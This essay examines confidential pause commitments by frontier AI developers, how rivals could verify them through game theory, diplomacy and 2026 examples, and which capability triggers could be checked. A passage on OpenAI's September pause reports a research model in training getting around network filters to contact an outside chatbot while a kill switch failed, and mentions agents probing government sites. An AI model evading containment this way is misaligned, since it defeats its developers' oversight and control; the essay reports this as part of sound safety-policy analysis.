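# Confidential safety commitments by AI developers and how they could be verified

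## What a confidential safety commitment is

A confidential safety commitment is a partly private promise by an AI developer or a government to take a safety measure once an AI model reaches a certain point. For example, a developer might promise to pause training, the long and costly computation that gives a model its abilities, but keep private the point at which it would pause or how close it already is to that point. Such promises matter most among frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. These companies compete closely, so each has information to hide from the others and a reason to care whether the others would ever stop training.

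Suppose two developers, A and B, test their models on the same capability index, which combines many tests into one whole-number score from 100 to 300. A intends to pause training when one of its models reaches 180, and B intends to pause at 200. Neither wants the other to know its threshold. If B learned A's threshold, it could plan its spending and launches around A stopping twenty points earlier. If A learned B's, it might wonder why it should stop at 180. Yet each would probably be more willing to pause if it were sure the other had a threshold too.

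A and B are hypothetical, and no two frontier developers have announced an arrangement like theirs. But companies have published promises with the same basic structure since 2023, and those show what such a promise has to contain.

### The parts of the promise

A threshold commitment is a promise to take a stated safety action if a stated measurement reaches a stated level. For example, developer A's full commitment might be to stop a training run if the model scores 180 or more on the index, and to restart it only when an outside reviewer accepts A's safety measures. The promise would bind A for two years, and the reviewer would settle any dispute about the score.

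The measurement here is the index, and the measurement and level together, "180 or more on the index", make up the trigger. Real triggers are rarely this clear. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety policy of the company that makes the Claude models, one threshold is the point at which a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. Because the policy was public, readers soon noticed that this could mean doubling either the pace at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. Within six weeks Anthropic had reworded the policy to specify the pace of capabilities.

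The promised action also varies more than the word "pause" suggests. A company can hold back deployment, meaning use of the model by customers or staff, while it carries on training. It can also stop development itself, which costs more. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, covered twelve published company policies. Nine contained capability thresholds, nine contained conditions for halting deployment and eight contained conditions for halting development. (The survey predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.)

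Another element is the condition for resuming, which is easy to leave vague. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the early training of its next model from November to January. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, he presented the delay as a proactive step, not a response to a security or safety risk, so this was a real pause without a trigger. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research continued and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with progress on security by January, a condition that only Anthropic can judge.

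Duration covers both how long the pause lasts and how long the promise binds, which people tend to confuse. Amodei's delay was to last at least six weeks. A promise to pause may go unused for years, and it is worth little if the company can cancel it the week before it would take effect. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic may change the terms with its board's approval, as long as it publishes the new version by the day it applies.

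Finally, a commitment needs an adjudicator, the person or body that decides whether a model has met the trigger and whether work may restart. In Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a designated "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, and some cases also require board approval. Outside reviewers may publish their disagreement but cannot overrule anyone. The reviewer in A's imagined promise has much more power than these outside reviewers.

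### What a developer can hide, and from whom

A confidential commitment is a threshold commitment with at least one part hidden from the public or from rivals. "Secret" is too coarse a word for this, because a developer can hide any of four things while showing the rest:

- **That the commitment exists.** A's board adopts the 180 rule and tells nobody outside. The rule can still guide A, but it cannot influence B.
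- **The terms.** A announces that it has a pausing level on the index and keeps the number to itself. This is the situation A and B would like to be in.
- **The current readings.** A publishes the 180 and does not reveal that its newest model scored 176.
- **Who the parties are.** An auditor announces that two frontier developers have lodged pausing levels with it, and does not name them. With so few companies at the frontier, outsiders could make a fair guess.

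Current practice comes closest to hiding readings. Companies publish their thresholds, at least in words, and hold back some of the evidence about where their models stand. Anthropic, for instance, has committed to publishing a risk report on its models every three to six months, with some passages removed. The four are also connected. If B can see A's readings and sees A stop training at 181, B can roughly infer A's level.

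Whom information is withheld from matters as much as what is withheld. The recipient of a commitment is the person or body whose behaviour it is meant to affect, and there are three obvious candidates. A rival wants to know that it will not lose its competitive position by holding back. A government wants warning, and perhaps grounds to intervene. The public, including customers and journalists, wants a way to judge whether the company is behaving as it said it would.

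These recipients do not need the same information. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, lists what a developer could disclose before a large training run: the start and end dates, the amount of computing, the expected capability level and whether the model will come near a risk threshold. Governments could use this to prepare cyber defences and schedule safety testing, and schools and job centres could use some of it too. But competitors could infer release dates and costs from the same figures. On security, Belfield suggests that the company tell the public that its protections are good enough to meet its commitments, and tell its home government which of five security levels, defined by the research organisation RAND, it has reached.

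A could do the same with its pausing level, telling a government that the level is 180 and the public only that a level exists. B is the awkward case because it is the recipient whose conduct A most wants to change and also the one A least wants to tell.

### From if-then commitments to the Seoul clause

Threshold commitments began as public documents. In September 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, set out the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. A developer would state which dangerous capabilities it could handle safely with its current protections, test for them, and pause further capability gains if its protections fell behind. Anthropic adopted the first such policy that month. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level.

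These promises are generally called if-then commitments. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank, describes them as promises that protections Y must be in place if a model has capability X, and that the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to add them. Their appeal was partly political, because people who expect dangerous capabilities next year and people who never expect them can sign the same promise. The sceptics think it will require little of them beyond some testing.

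Openness was part of the original design. METR listed accountability among the components of a good policy. Accountability included letting outside stakeholders verify that the developer was keeping its word, or notice if it was not. But METR also allowed an escape clause under which a developer might continue because its rivals' work had become too dangerous to leave unanswered. A developer that invoked the clause was to say so explicitly to its employees, its board and state authorities, though METR did not list rivals or the public.

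Governments took up the idea at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the text, lists sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and China's Zhipu.ai. Each company voluntarily agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

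Clause VII of the document commits signatories to being publicly transparent about how they carry out the other commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive details "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share what they withhold from the public with trusted actors, including their home governments or a body those governments appoint, "as appropriate". Belfield reads the exception as requiring a company to weigh commercial sensitivity against the public benefit of disclosure, so sensitivity alone is not enough to justify withholding information.

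On a plain reading, A could keep its 180 from the public and from B if publishing it would do more commercial damage than public good, but A should then tell its own government. A could not hide that it has thresholds, because every signatory also undertook to publish a safety framework. The text does not specify who weighs the damage against the good, so in practice A would. Nothing in the clause requires A to tell B's government anything if B is based in another country. A closing note requires that it be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but does not specify who should be able to do so.

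California has since slightly limited what developers can keep secret. Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. A private level at which a developer would pause would either fall under that framework or exist alongside it.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its original promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that preset capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, because its models had clearly come near some thresholds but the available tests could not show whether they had crossed them. Competition was the other major reason. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's remark that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were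 "blazing ahead".

The new policy that replaced the old promise is closer to the problem of A and B. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is the only developer that has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such a case, it will match their safety standard, and delay if it must. These terms are public, but whether either condition is met depends on facts inside other companies, and Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell.

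Anthropic went further in June with *When AI builds itself*, an essay about AI systems that could develop their own successors. In it, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark announced that the Anthropic Institute would work on systems for verifying that developers around the world had slowed or stopped. If such systems existed, they wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* dates the essay to 4 June and describes Anthropic as the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism.

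"We expect that we would" is a forecast about Anthropic's own conduct, which is weaker than a promise, and it depends on verification systems that did not exist when the essay appeared. It specifies no level and no measurement. Favaro and Clark acknowledge that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but the essay leaves all three open. The essay also assumes that the companies would agree to stop under the same conditions. A and B have no such agreement, and they are hiding the gap between 180 and 200.

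According to Anthropic, one company could pause immediately, but this would mostly change which company is ahead. In 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked every lab to stop large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) argues that this was because no lab could be confident the others would follow. Later initiatives also rely on companies acting together. They include the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary pact outlined in Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), and OpenAI's proposal, reported by UA.News, to limit how far AI may surpass people.

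### Why keep the terms private

Companies are most likely to cite their commercial position as the reason for keeping a commitment confidential. Competitors can learn about a model's performance and cost from its expected capability and how close it will come to a threshold. Belfield notes that a rival who knew a company's training schedule could change its own plans to beat it.

National security is another reason for confidentiality. Anthropic can remove passages from its public risk reports for reasons that include export controls, national security restrictions and the danger that someone could use the information to cause harm. A government that made its own threshold commitment would presumably rely on national security more than on any other reason.

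The last common reason is to protect the tests. A model may score well because it has memorised similar problems, so, as the Carnegie Endowment primer explains, test designers often try to keep questions and answers off the public web, where they could end up in training data. This is a good reason to hide the questions but a weaker one for hiding the level, because A is the party best placed to game its own threshold and already knows what it is.

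A major objection to confidential commitments is that outsiders cannot hold a developer to terms they have not seen. Under a useful test in Anthropic's policy, a report is "significantly redacted" if someone who reads only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. A commitment with a hidden trigger fails that test for everyone who has not seen the trigger. When Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause, journalists could report the change because the earlier policy was public and they could compare it with the new one. If A moved its hidden level to 190 the morning after its model scored 179, neither B nor anyone else outside the company could make that comparison.

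## Deciding whether the commitment can work while secret

If A can raise its hidden level overnight without anyone knowing, B has little reason to plan around it. The economist Thomas Schelling described the underlying problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Suppose a buyer values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000, forfeiting $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would cost him more than the house is worth to him. A seller who sees proof of the bet may as well accept $16,000, so the buyer has gained by giving up an option. If the seller never hears of the bet, she may hold out for $18,000, and the buyer will have to walk away from a house he wanted. A would be in a similar position if it stopped at 180 while B, unaware of the rule, kept training.

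### What B has to see

Schelling's seller sees proof, whereas B would have an auditor's report at best, or outward signs such as a postponed launch. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) found that even slight noise in the second player's observation of the first player's move eliminates the first mover's advantage.

To see why, suppose A decides first whether to slow down, and B then decides whether to do the same. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's, on an arbitrary scale.

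| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 8, 8 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

If B sees A's move perfectly, B slows when A slows (getting 8 rather than 5) and races when A races (getting 5 rather than 0). A gets 8 by slowing and 5 by racing, so it slows.

Now suppose B relies on a report that is wrong 1% of the time. If B is certain that A will slow, it will treat a report of racing as one of those errors and slow anyway. But then A can race and get 10, so B cannot be certain that A will slow. If each company has to settle on one course of action, the only stable outcome is that both race.

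*Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) showed that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out mixed strategies, in which players randomize between actions. If mixed strategies are allowed and the noise is small, his game always has an equilibrium close to the one with perfect observation. In the example with 1% errors, A slows 99.4% of the time in that equilibrium. B always slows after a report of slowing, and slows 59% of the time after a report of racing. A's average payoff is 7.97, so it loses almost nothing. However, the game has another mixed equilibrium in which A hardly ever slows, and the mathematics alone does not determine which one real companies would reach.

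Experimental evidence favours the more hopeful reading. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (2000) had people play four versions of a game like Bagwell's, with signals of varying quality, and found no support for his result among experienced players. But two AI developers might play only once, without the chance to gain that experience.

Having to pay to observe a commitment can undermine it as much as noise can. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) found that in many standard games, if the second player has to pay even a small cost to observe the first, the payoffs are the same as if it could not observe at all. If the second player is already sure what it will see, it has no reason to pay to look, and if it doesn't look, the first player has no reason to keep its word. This is an argument for A to pay for the verification and to have the result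 sent to B whether or not B asks.

The second player in these models can use the first player's payoffs to work out what the first player will do. But B does not know what A's board has adopted or whether anyone could enforce it, so it starts out uncertain, and even an imperfect report can change its mind.

### Who has to be convinced

A may make a commitment for reasons unrelated to B, and secrecy undermines some of those reasons much less.

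One reason for A to make the commitment is to bind itself. A's directors might worry that in a year's time, with a launch due and investors impatient, they would talk themselves out of stopping at 180. The commitment can work without B knowing about it, but A needs someone who can enforce the rule against its own managers, such as an outside reviewer with a contractual right to halt the run. Without such a person, the 180 limit is only an intention, whether or not A publishes it. A also bears all the losses from stopping and gets no restraint from B in return.

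Another purpose of a secret commitment is to help a government prepare, which it can do even if the government doubts that A will stop. The government can compare A's latest scores with the level at which A promised to stop, and use this to judge when to consider stepping in. It needs accurate scores early, so even a sincere promise would be of little use if the scores that came with it were three months old.

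Reassuring B is harder than either, because B has to believe in a promise whose terms A is hiding from it.

### How much belief is enough

In the table, B gets 5 from racing whatever A does. If B thinks A will stop with probability *p*, slowing gives it 8*p* on average. So B slows only if 8*p* is more than 5, or *p* is above 0.625.

A is "bound" if something will make it stop at a level low enough to matter to B. Suppose B initially thinks there is a 40% chance that A is bound, and that an unbound A would never stop. A then hires a verifier that announces only "pass" or "fail". The verifier always passes a bound A, but it also passes an unbound A 20% of the time.

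Suppose that, to B, 100 companies all look like A. Forty are bound and all of them pass, while 12 of the 60 unbound companies also pass. So 40 of the 52 companies that pass are bound, or 77%. That is above the 62.5% threshold, so B slows.

If the verifier passes half of the unbound companies, 30 of them pass, so only 40 of the 70 passes are genuine. B's belief then rises only to 0.57, and B races. B breaks even if the verifier passes 40% of the unbound companies, since 24 of them then pass and 62.5% of all passes are genuine.

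How good the verifier has to be depends heavily on how much B trusts A to begin with:

| B's starting belief that A is bound | Break-even rate of false passes |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 15% |
| 0.4 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 60% |

If B already thinks the chance that the other company will keep its commitment is above 0.625, B will slow development without a verifier. A company with a record of breaking its promises needs a much stricter verifier to convince B.

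Wrongly failing an honest company does less damage to the value of a pass. If the 20% verifier also failed a quarter of the bound companies, 30 of its 42 passes (71%) would still be genuine, and B would still slow after a pass. The ten honest companies that failed would have good reason to complain.

B also benefits from the verifier. Without it, B races and gets 5. With the 20% verifier, B's average payoff is 5.6, because it gets 8 in the 40 cases of genuine restraint, nothing in the 12 cases where an unbound company fools it, and 5 in the rest. Unlike the second player in Morgan and Vardy's models, B would pay for the service, up to 0.6, because it is unsure what the verifier will find.

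Some critics of real proposals also worry about false passes. Common Dreams quotes Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, on the legislation that Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlined on 30 November. They argue that regulators cannot reliably determine a model's future dangers, and that companies could "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". If they are right about how easily a dangerous developer would get that approval, seeing it should hardly change B's mind.

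If the verifier certifies only that A has a pausing level, A could set it at 300, the top of the index, and pass without lying. The verifier therefore has to certify something about the level itself, such as that it is no higher than 210, which reveals to B a little of what A wanted to hide.

### When belief is not enough

So far, B has gained nothing extra by racing against a rival that has stopped. Suppose instead that B, like A, gets 10 from racing while its rival is stopped, because B could take A's customers during the pause. Slowing still gives B 8*p*, but racing now gives it 10*p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 + 5*p*. Even if B is certain that A will stop, racing gives it 10 and slowing gives it 8, so B will race however accurate the verifier is.

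This is the prisoner's dilemma, a term Axios applied to the leading AI companies in July 2026. More than 1,200 of their employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. The signatories acknowledged that slowing down alone would be too damaging for any lab. But that is true in both versions of the game, because B gains nothing by slowing alone in either. The versions differ in whether a company would take advantage of a rival that had already stopped. There is little evidence on this beyond what companies say about themselves, such as the Anthropic Institute's statement that it expects Anthropic would pause if others verifiably did.

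A can improve matters by promising to stop at 180 only while B slows too, and to resume if B races. B then gets 5 from racing, as before, instead of 10, and the threshold returns to 0.625.

However, B collects the larger payoff from racing until A notices. Suppose payoffs build up evenly over the pause and B's belief in A's promise is 0.77, as it was with the good verifier. Then B gains by cheating unless A notices within the first 30% of the pause, which is less than 13 days of a six-week pause. So A needs a fast way to check B's training, and B still needs assurance about A's rule.

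### Disclosing only to those who reciprocate

The facts that would convince B are often the ones A most wants to hide. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example of this problem, in which two countries are on the verge of war over territory. Country 1 offers to split the territory, but does not know whether country 2's army is weak or strong. If the army is strong, country 2 would like to prove it and get a better offer. But inspectors measuring the army would also learn which of two places is its weak point.

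Country 1 would not launch a sneak attack based on a guess, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one. Once it knows the location, attacking would be worthwhile. Country 2 therefore keeps out inspectors, who could reveal the location. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, its offer is too low for a strong country 2 to accept, and they fight a war that proof of strength could have prevented.

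A is in much the same position with the test results and training plans that would show B the 180 is real.

Economists usually expect secrets like this to unravel. If players can prove what they know, those with good news will prove it, and the others will assume the worst about anyone who keeps quiet. So B could take A's silence as a sign that A has no pausing level. But because of the weak point, an honest country or company might keep quiet anyway.

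In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each player makes both its actions and its disclosures depend on what the others have committed to. Each player submits a "device", which is a rule fixed in advance. For A and B, the rule might be: "If you have submitted this same rule, I will show you my level and stop as agreed. If not, I will show you nothing and race." The companies submit their rules simultaneously, so neither has to reveal its level first.

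DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem, a game theory result that describes every outcome self-interested players can sustain. In the games they study, players can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each of them, on average and given what it privately knows, at least as much as it could get while the others were punishing it. This includes every efficient outcome, meaning one in which no player could do better without another doing worse. Earlier work by Françoise Forges let players make their actions conditional, but not their disclosures, and also required that nobody could gain by lying about their private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop this requirement because nobody in their model can lie.

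Under that assumption, a player may refuse to disclose, but whatever it does disclose has to be true. A could stay silent about its level, but it could not show B a 180 when its board had adopted 220. The theorem therefore assumes a guarantee of truthful disclosure that A and B don't have.

The devices also bind what the players do afterwards, so a country that has seen the weak point can be held to a promise not to attack it. Companies would find it difficult to bind themselves in this way. *Conditional Recall* (2025), a paper about sharing private information between AI agents, argues that the fundamental problem is that parties cannot credibly promise not to exploit information once they have it. The paper traces the idea to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who observed that a buyer wants to inspect information before paying for it, but gets it for free by inspecting it. B's managers could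 sincerely promise to ignore A's training schedule and still let it affect their plans.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also describe how computer programs could carry out such rules by reading each other's code. Each program checks whether the other would disclose and cooperate. Two programs running this check could simulate each other forever, so each has a small probability, ε, of cooperating without checking. A program that exploits this can gain at most *u*((1 − ε)⁻² − 1), where *u* is the largest payoff in the game. If ε is 1% and the largest payoff is 10, the gain is at most about 0.2.

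They acknowledge that today's institutions and AI systems lack the transparency and commitment power this requires. A program's owner would have to show that the code it shared really governed its behaviour, and the code itself might reveal secrets. They suggest, among other things, a secure box in which copies of AI agents inspect one another. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to pass on something that another agent had refused to disclose. It seems best to treat the theorem as an upper limit on what A and B could achieve without a trusted third party.

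### Private promises in diplomacy

Governments have long made private promises to their rivals, so there is some evidence on whether secret commitments can work. *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) points out that secret reassurance has sometimes led to cooperation and even peace between old enemies. Many theorists had expected it to fail because it is "cheap talk", meaning that a hostile leader can offer it as easily as a friendly one.

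Her explanation is that secrecy itself can put the leader at risk. If a leader who faces strong opposition at home reassures an enemy in private, the enemy can hurt the leader politically by exposing the talks. A leader who did not mean the promise would be less willing to run that risk. Her cases are Richard Nixon's secret assurances to China in 1971–72 and the secret Israeli-Palestinian talks that led to the 1993 Oslo accord. In both, exposure would have given the leaders' domestic opponents a great deal to use against them.

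Two cases in which secret talks produced results cannot show how often private reassurance fails, and failed secret talks presumably leave fewer traces for historians. A leader's willingness to risk exposure is also better evidence of what the leader wants today than of what the country will do in five years. Nixon told the Chinese he meant to normalise relations in his second term, but he resigned in 1974, and the United States did not recognise Beijing until 1979. A's chief executive might also have left before a model scores 180.

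The mechanism may be weaker still for AI companies. If A privately told B about the 180, B could use the threat of a leak to pressure A only if a leak would hurt A. Anthropic announced its own delay eleven days after its stock-market debut, which hardly suggests that it feared investors finding out. A leaked agreement between competitors could cause antitrust trouble for A, but also for B, so B would have little to gain from leaking it.

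A different argument is that pretending to cooperate is hard. In *Costly Concealment*, Yoder and Spaniel (2022) model states that look cooperative while secretly planning hostile policies. They argue that cooperative appearances can be credible in themselves because this concealment is burdensome. A company that pretended to pause would have to hide its computing use from many of its own staff and eventually explain where its next model came from. So even an unverified pause should be somewhat credible to B, and more so if cheating is hard to hide.

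Secrecy also limits how much the partners can do together. The blogger entirelyacademicobs, in *Veiled Vows and Bargaining Blunders*, notes that secret alliances have to be shallower than public ones, because deeper cooperation, such as basing troops on an ally's territory, would reveal the alliance. Inspectors in A's data centres would likewise reveal the arrangement if A and B wanted to hide that it existed. Going public later can also be difficult. Kuo (2020), in *Secrecy among Friends*, finds that states press their covert partners to avoid later public pacts, so each secret agreement strengthens the incentive to keep the next one secret.

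### What rivals could check in 2026

Two frontier developers held back in the autumn of 2026, so it is possible to ask what a rival could have known at the time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had already set a standard for such actions when he told Fortune (2026) in early September that temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

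OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". The pause was already public by 26 September, when an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed it to Axios for a report by Mills (2026), in *Scoop*.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands* reports that on 20 September, a research model in training got around OpenAI's network filters and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic kill switch failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluations and tool use by its most capable models. A spokesperson said it would resume training "only when we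 are confident" that additional safeguards and alignment improvements were in place.

The September pause is separate from an earlier slowdown, which Heath (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* says the slowdown included a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on models intended for deployment. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold at the time. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* therefore counted the September pause as the company's second in three months.

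A rival could therefore have read about the September pause within a week of the incident, but would have had trouble verifying it. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. This was the clearest outward sign of the pause, but a company can hold back a release and continue training. OpenAI's November statement gives no start or end date for the pause and mentions no outside check. In the same statement, OpenAI complains of making safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, a complaint its rivals could have made about OpenAI in September.

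OpenAI published how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time. A rival might check these figures for signs of a pause, but it would be relying on OpenAI's own reporting and would see it two months late.

Even if the pause happened as described, it is fairly weak evidence that OpenAI would keep a promise to stop. No public threshold had required the pause, and many companies would stop training after a kill switch failed. Suppose a company with no binding commitment would pause after such an incident 80% of the time, and a bound company always would. A rival that initially saw a 0.4 probability that the company was bound should then raise it only to about 0.45, well short of 0.625.

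Anthropic's November delay to pretraining, the first stage of training, is better evidence in one respect, because by Amodei's account no incident prompted it. A company not bound by a commitment would have had less reason to delay, but it might still have had some, since Amodei announced the delay in an essay promoting his own proposals for AI legislation. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI, whom Common Dreams also quotes, responded that Anthropic had to be judged on its actions and pointed to its lobbying record.

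A rival might have noticed how Anthropic was using its staff and computing resources. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, including senior technical leaders, and had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. A competitor that recruits from the same small group of people might well hear about the staff moves. But these measures would make sense even if Anthropic were not delaying a model, so they do not confirm a delay.

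A delay is also harder to verify than a pause. A rival checking a pause needs to know that a training run was under way and then stopped, while a rival checking a delay needs to know when the run would otherwise have started. Anthropic's essay disclosed the planned November start only on the last day of November, so a company that wouldn't have been ready before January could have made the same announcement.

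Someone with access to Anthropic's internal plans could have ruled this out, and the company had recently given outsiders access for a different purpose. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, METR's researchers reviewed internal data, interviewed staff, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A similar review in October could have recorded the planned start date, and a short visit in December could have confirmed that the run had not begun.

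*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi's commentary on Amodei's proposals, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI have not given outside evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Without some access of this kind, a rival would have to wait for the finished model and work backwards from its release date. That could take months, but in the example of A and B, the company that had stopped needed to catch a cheat within 13 days.

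## Choosing a trigger that can be checked

Whoever checks on A also has to agree with A about what counts as a score of 180. Suppose A runs the index on its new model and gets 178, but the outside reviewer gets 183. If the terms were public, B and everyone else could at least argue about which score should count. Under secret terms, A and the reviewer argue in private, and B sees only that A is still training, which it would also see if A had no rule.

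A company that never meant to stop can also get a pass more easily if the measurement is open to dispute. Suppose its model's true level is 182, and each version of the test adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of two points. A single agreed version would put the model below 180 about 16% of the time. If the company can run five versions and submit the lowest score, it gets below 180 about 58% of the time. In the earlier example, B stopped relying on the verifier once the verifier passed more than 40% of unbound companies, so this freedom alone would make the promise worthless to B.

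Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, warned in a call for research proposals that capability tests were not on track to fill their role in if-then commitments. A could use something other than a test score as its trigger, but every option has its own problems.

| Measure | Who can read it | Does it compare across companies? | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer; outsiders can estimate | Mostly | Get more ability from each operation |
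| Pretraining loss | Anyone with access to the base model | Only on the same text | Train a smaller base model and add more reinforcement learning |
| Benchmark index | Anyone who can run the model | Only with the same tests | Choose favourable tests, or test half-heartedly |
| Dangerous-capability tests | The developer and specialist testers | Poorly | Test half-heartedly |
| AI-driven research speed | Insiders | Poorly | Choose the baseline |

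### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Governments like it because a developer knows it roughly before the run starts, and because an operation at one developer is much the same as an operation at another. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observed that planned AI laws in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China largely assumed that more pretraining was the path to more capable models, just as companies were turning to other methods, such as having models reason for longer before answering.

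The assumption has become less reliable. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many far fewer. Outside estimates had been much higher, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). If A had promised in 2025 to stop at 10²⁶ operations and had then become as efficient as Anthropic, it could have trained most of a year's leading models without reaching its limit.

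### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

Pretraining loss is a measure of what the computing achieved. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If the text has *n* tokens and the model gave the correct ones probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

log-perplexity = −(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. Log-perplexity is the same thing as cross-entropy loss, or "loss" for short. For example, if a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, its loss is 0.77 and its perplexity is 2.15. It is about as uncertain as someone choosing between 2.15 equally likely options. Lower is better, so a limit on loss is a floor that the developer promises not to go below.

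On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using this measure to pace the industry in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He argued that a model's surprising new abilities come mainly from pretraining, and that later training only draws them out. As evidence, he published the losses of OpenAI's models on text held out of their training. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be.

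Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and to stay within each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a developer reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. But he did not settle what the milestone would be, how to measure it or who would verify it, as Reuters pointed out in a report relayed by International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

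He acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. How much OpenAI gave up is debatable. Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes, took the publication as proof that such numbers can't be very commercially sensitive. If he is right, A has less reason to hide its readings than it thinks. But OpenAI chose when to publish and what to include, whereas a company bound by a trigger would have to reveal its readings even when the timing was inconvenient.

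The figures also show how fast a reading can go out of date. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted a trend to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the old rate, getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years. At the new rate it would take less than five months. (The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is partly a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI's held-out dataset is small.)

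Comparing companies is harder, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two equally good models read the same 1,000 bytes of text and each has a total loss of 200 nats. If company A's model splits the text into 250 tokens, its loss per token is 0.80. If company B's splits it into 200, its loss per token is 1.00, and it looks much worse. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens gives both models the same score, 0.20 nats (0.29 bits) per byte. The companies' results are still hard to compare, because each company tests on its own text.

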